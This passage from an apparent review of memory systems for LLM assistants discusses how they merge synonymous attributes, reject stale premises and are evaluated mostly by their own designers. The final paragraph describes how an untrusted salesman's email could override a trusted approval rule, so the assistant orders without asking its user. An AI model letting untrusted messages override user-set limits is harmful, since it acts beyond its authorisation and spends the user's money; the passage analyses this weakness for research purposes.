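The model also has to recognise when two messages concern the same thing, such as a "5K PB" and a "personal best over 5 km". In the shortest stream, the model used 346 names for 239 attributes. Qin and Lu added a step that finds similar names and has the model judge whether they mean the same thing, which cut the rate of stale answers from 9.4% to 4.7%. Even with this step, 13% of the replaced facts in the longest stream had an old copy under another name.

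Links between different facts are even harder to handle, and each system depends on outside input for them. The researchers gave PACMI its links, CUPMem searches within a scheme its designers wrote, and StateWise needs a description of which actions can depend on which kinds of record.

The designers of these systems also ran most of the tests, often on benchmarks they had built. In one exception, *PACMI* tested an adapted version of CUPMem, which rejected only 43% of stale premises, compared with 75% to 78% for the original on STALE. This suggests that CUPMem's success with stale premises may not carry over to other tests. It is not a failed replication, because the questions were different and the adaptation left out the search for indirect consequences.

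Another problem is deciding who may change a record. Qin and Lu acknowledge that the model in Provenant Memory doesn't weigh a source's authority, so an untrusted message can supersede a trusted value. The Brook salesman's email could then be treated as revoking the approval rule, and the assistant would place its next large order without asking Priya.
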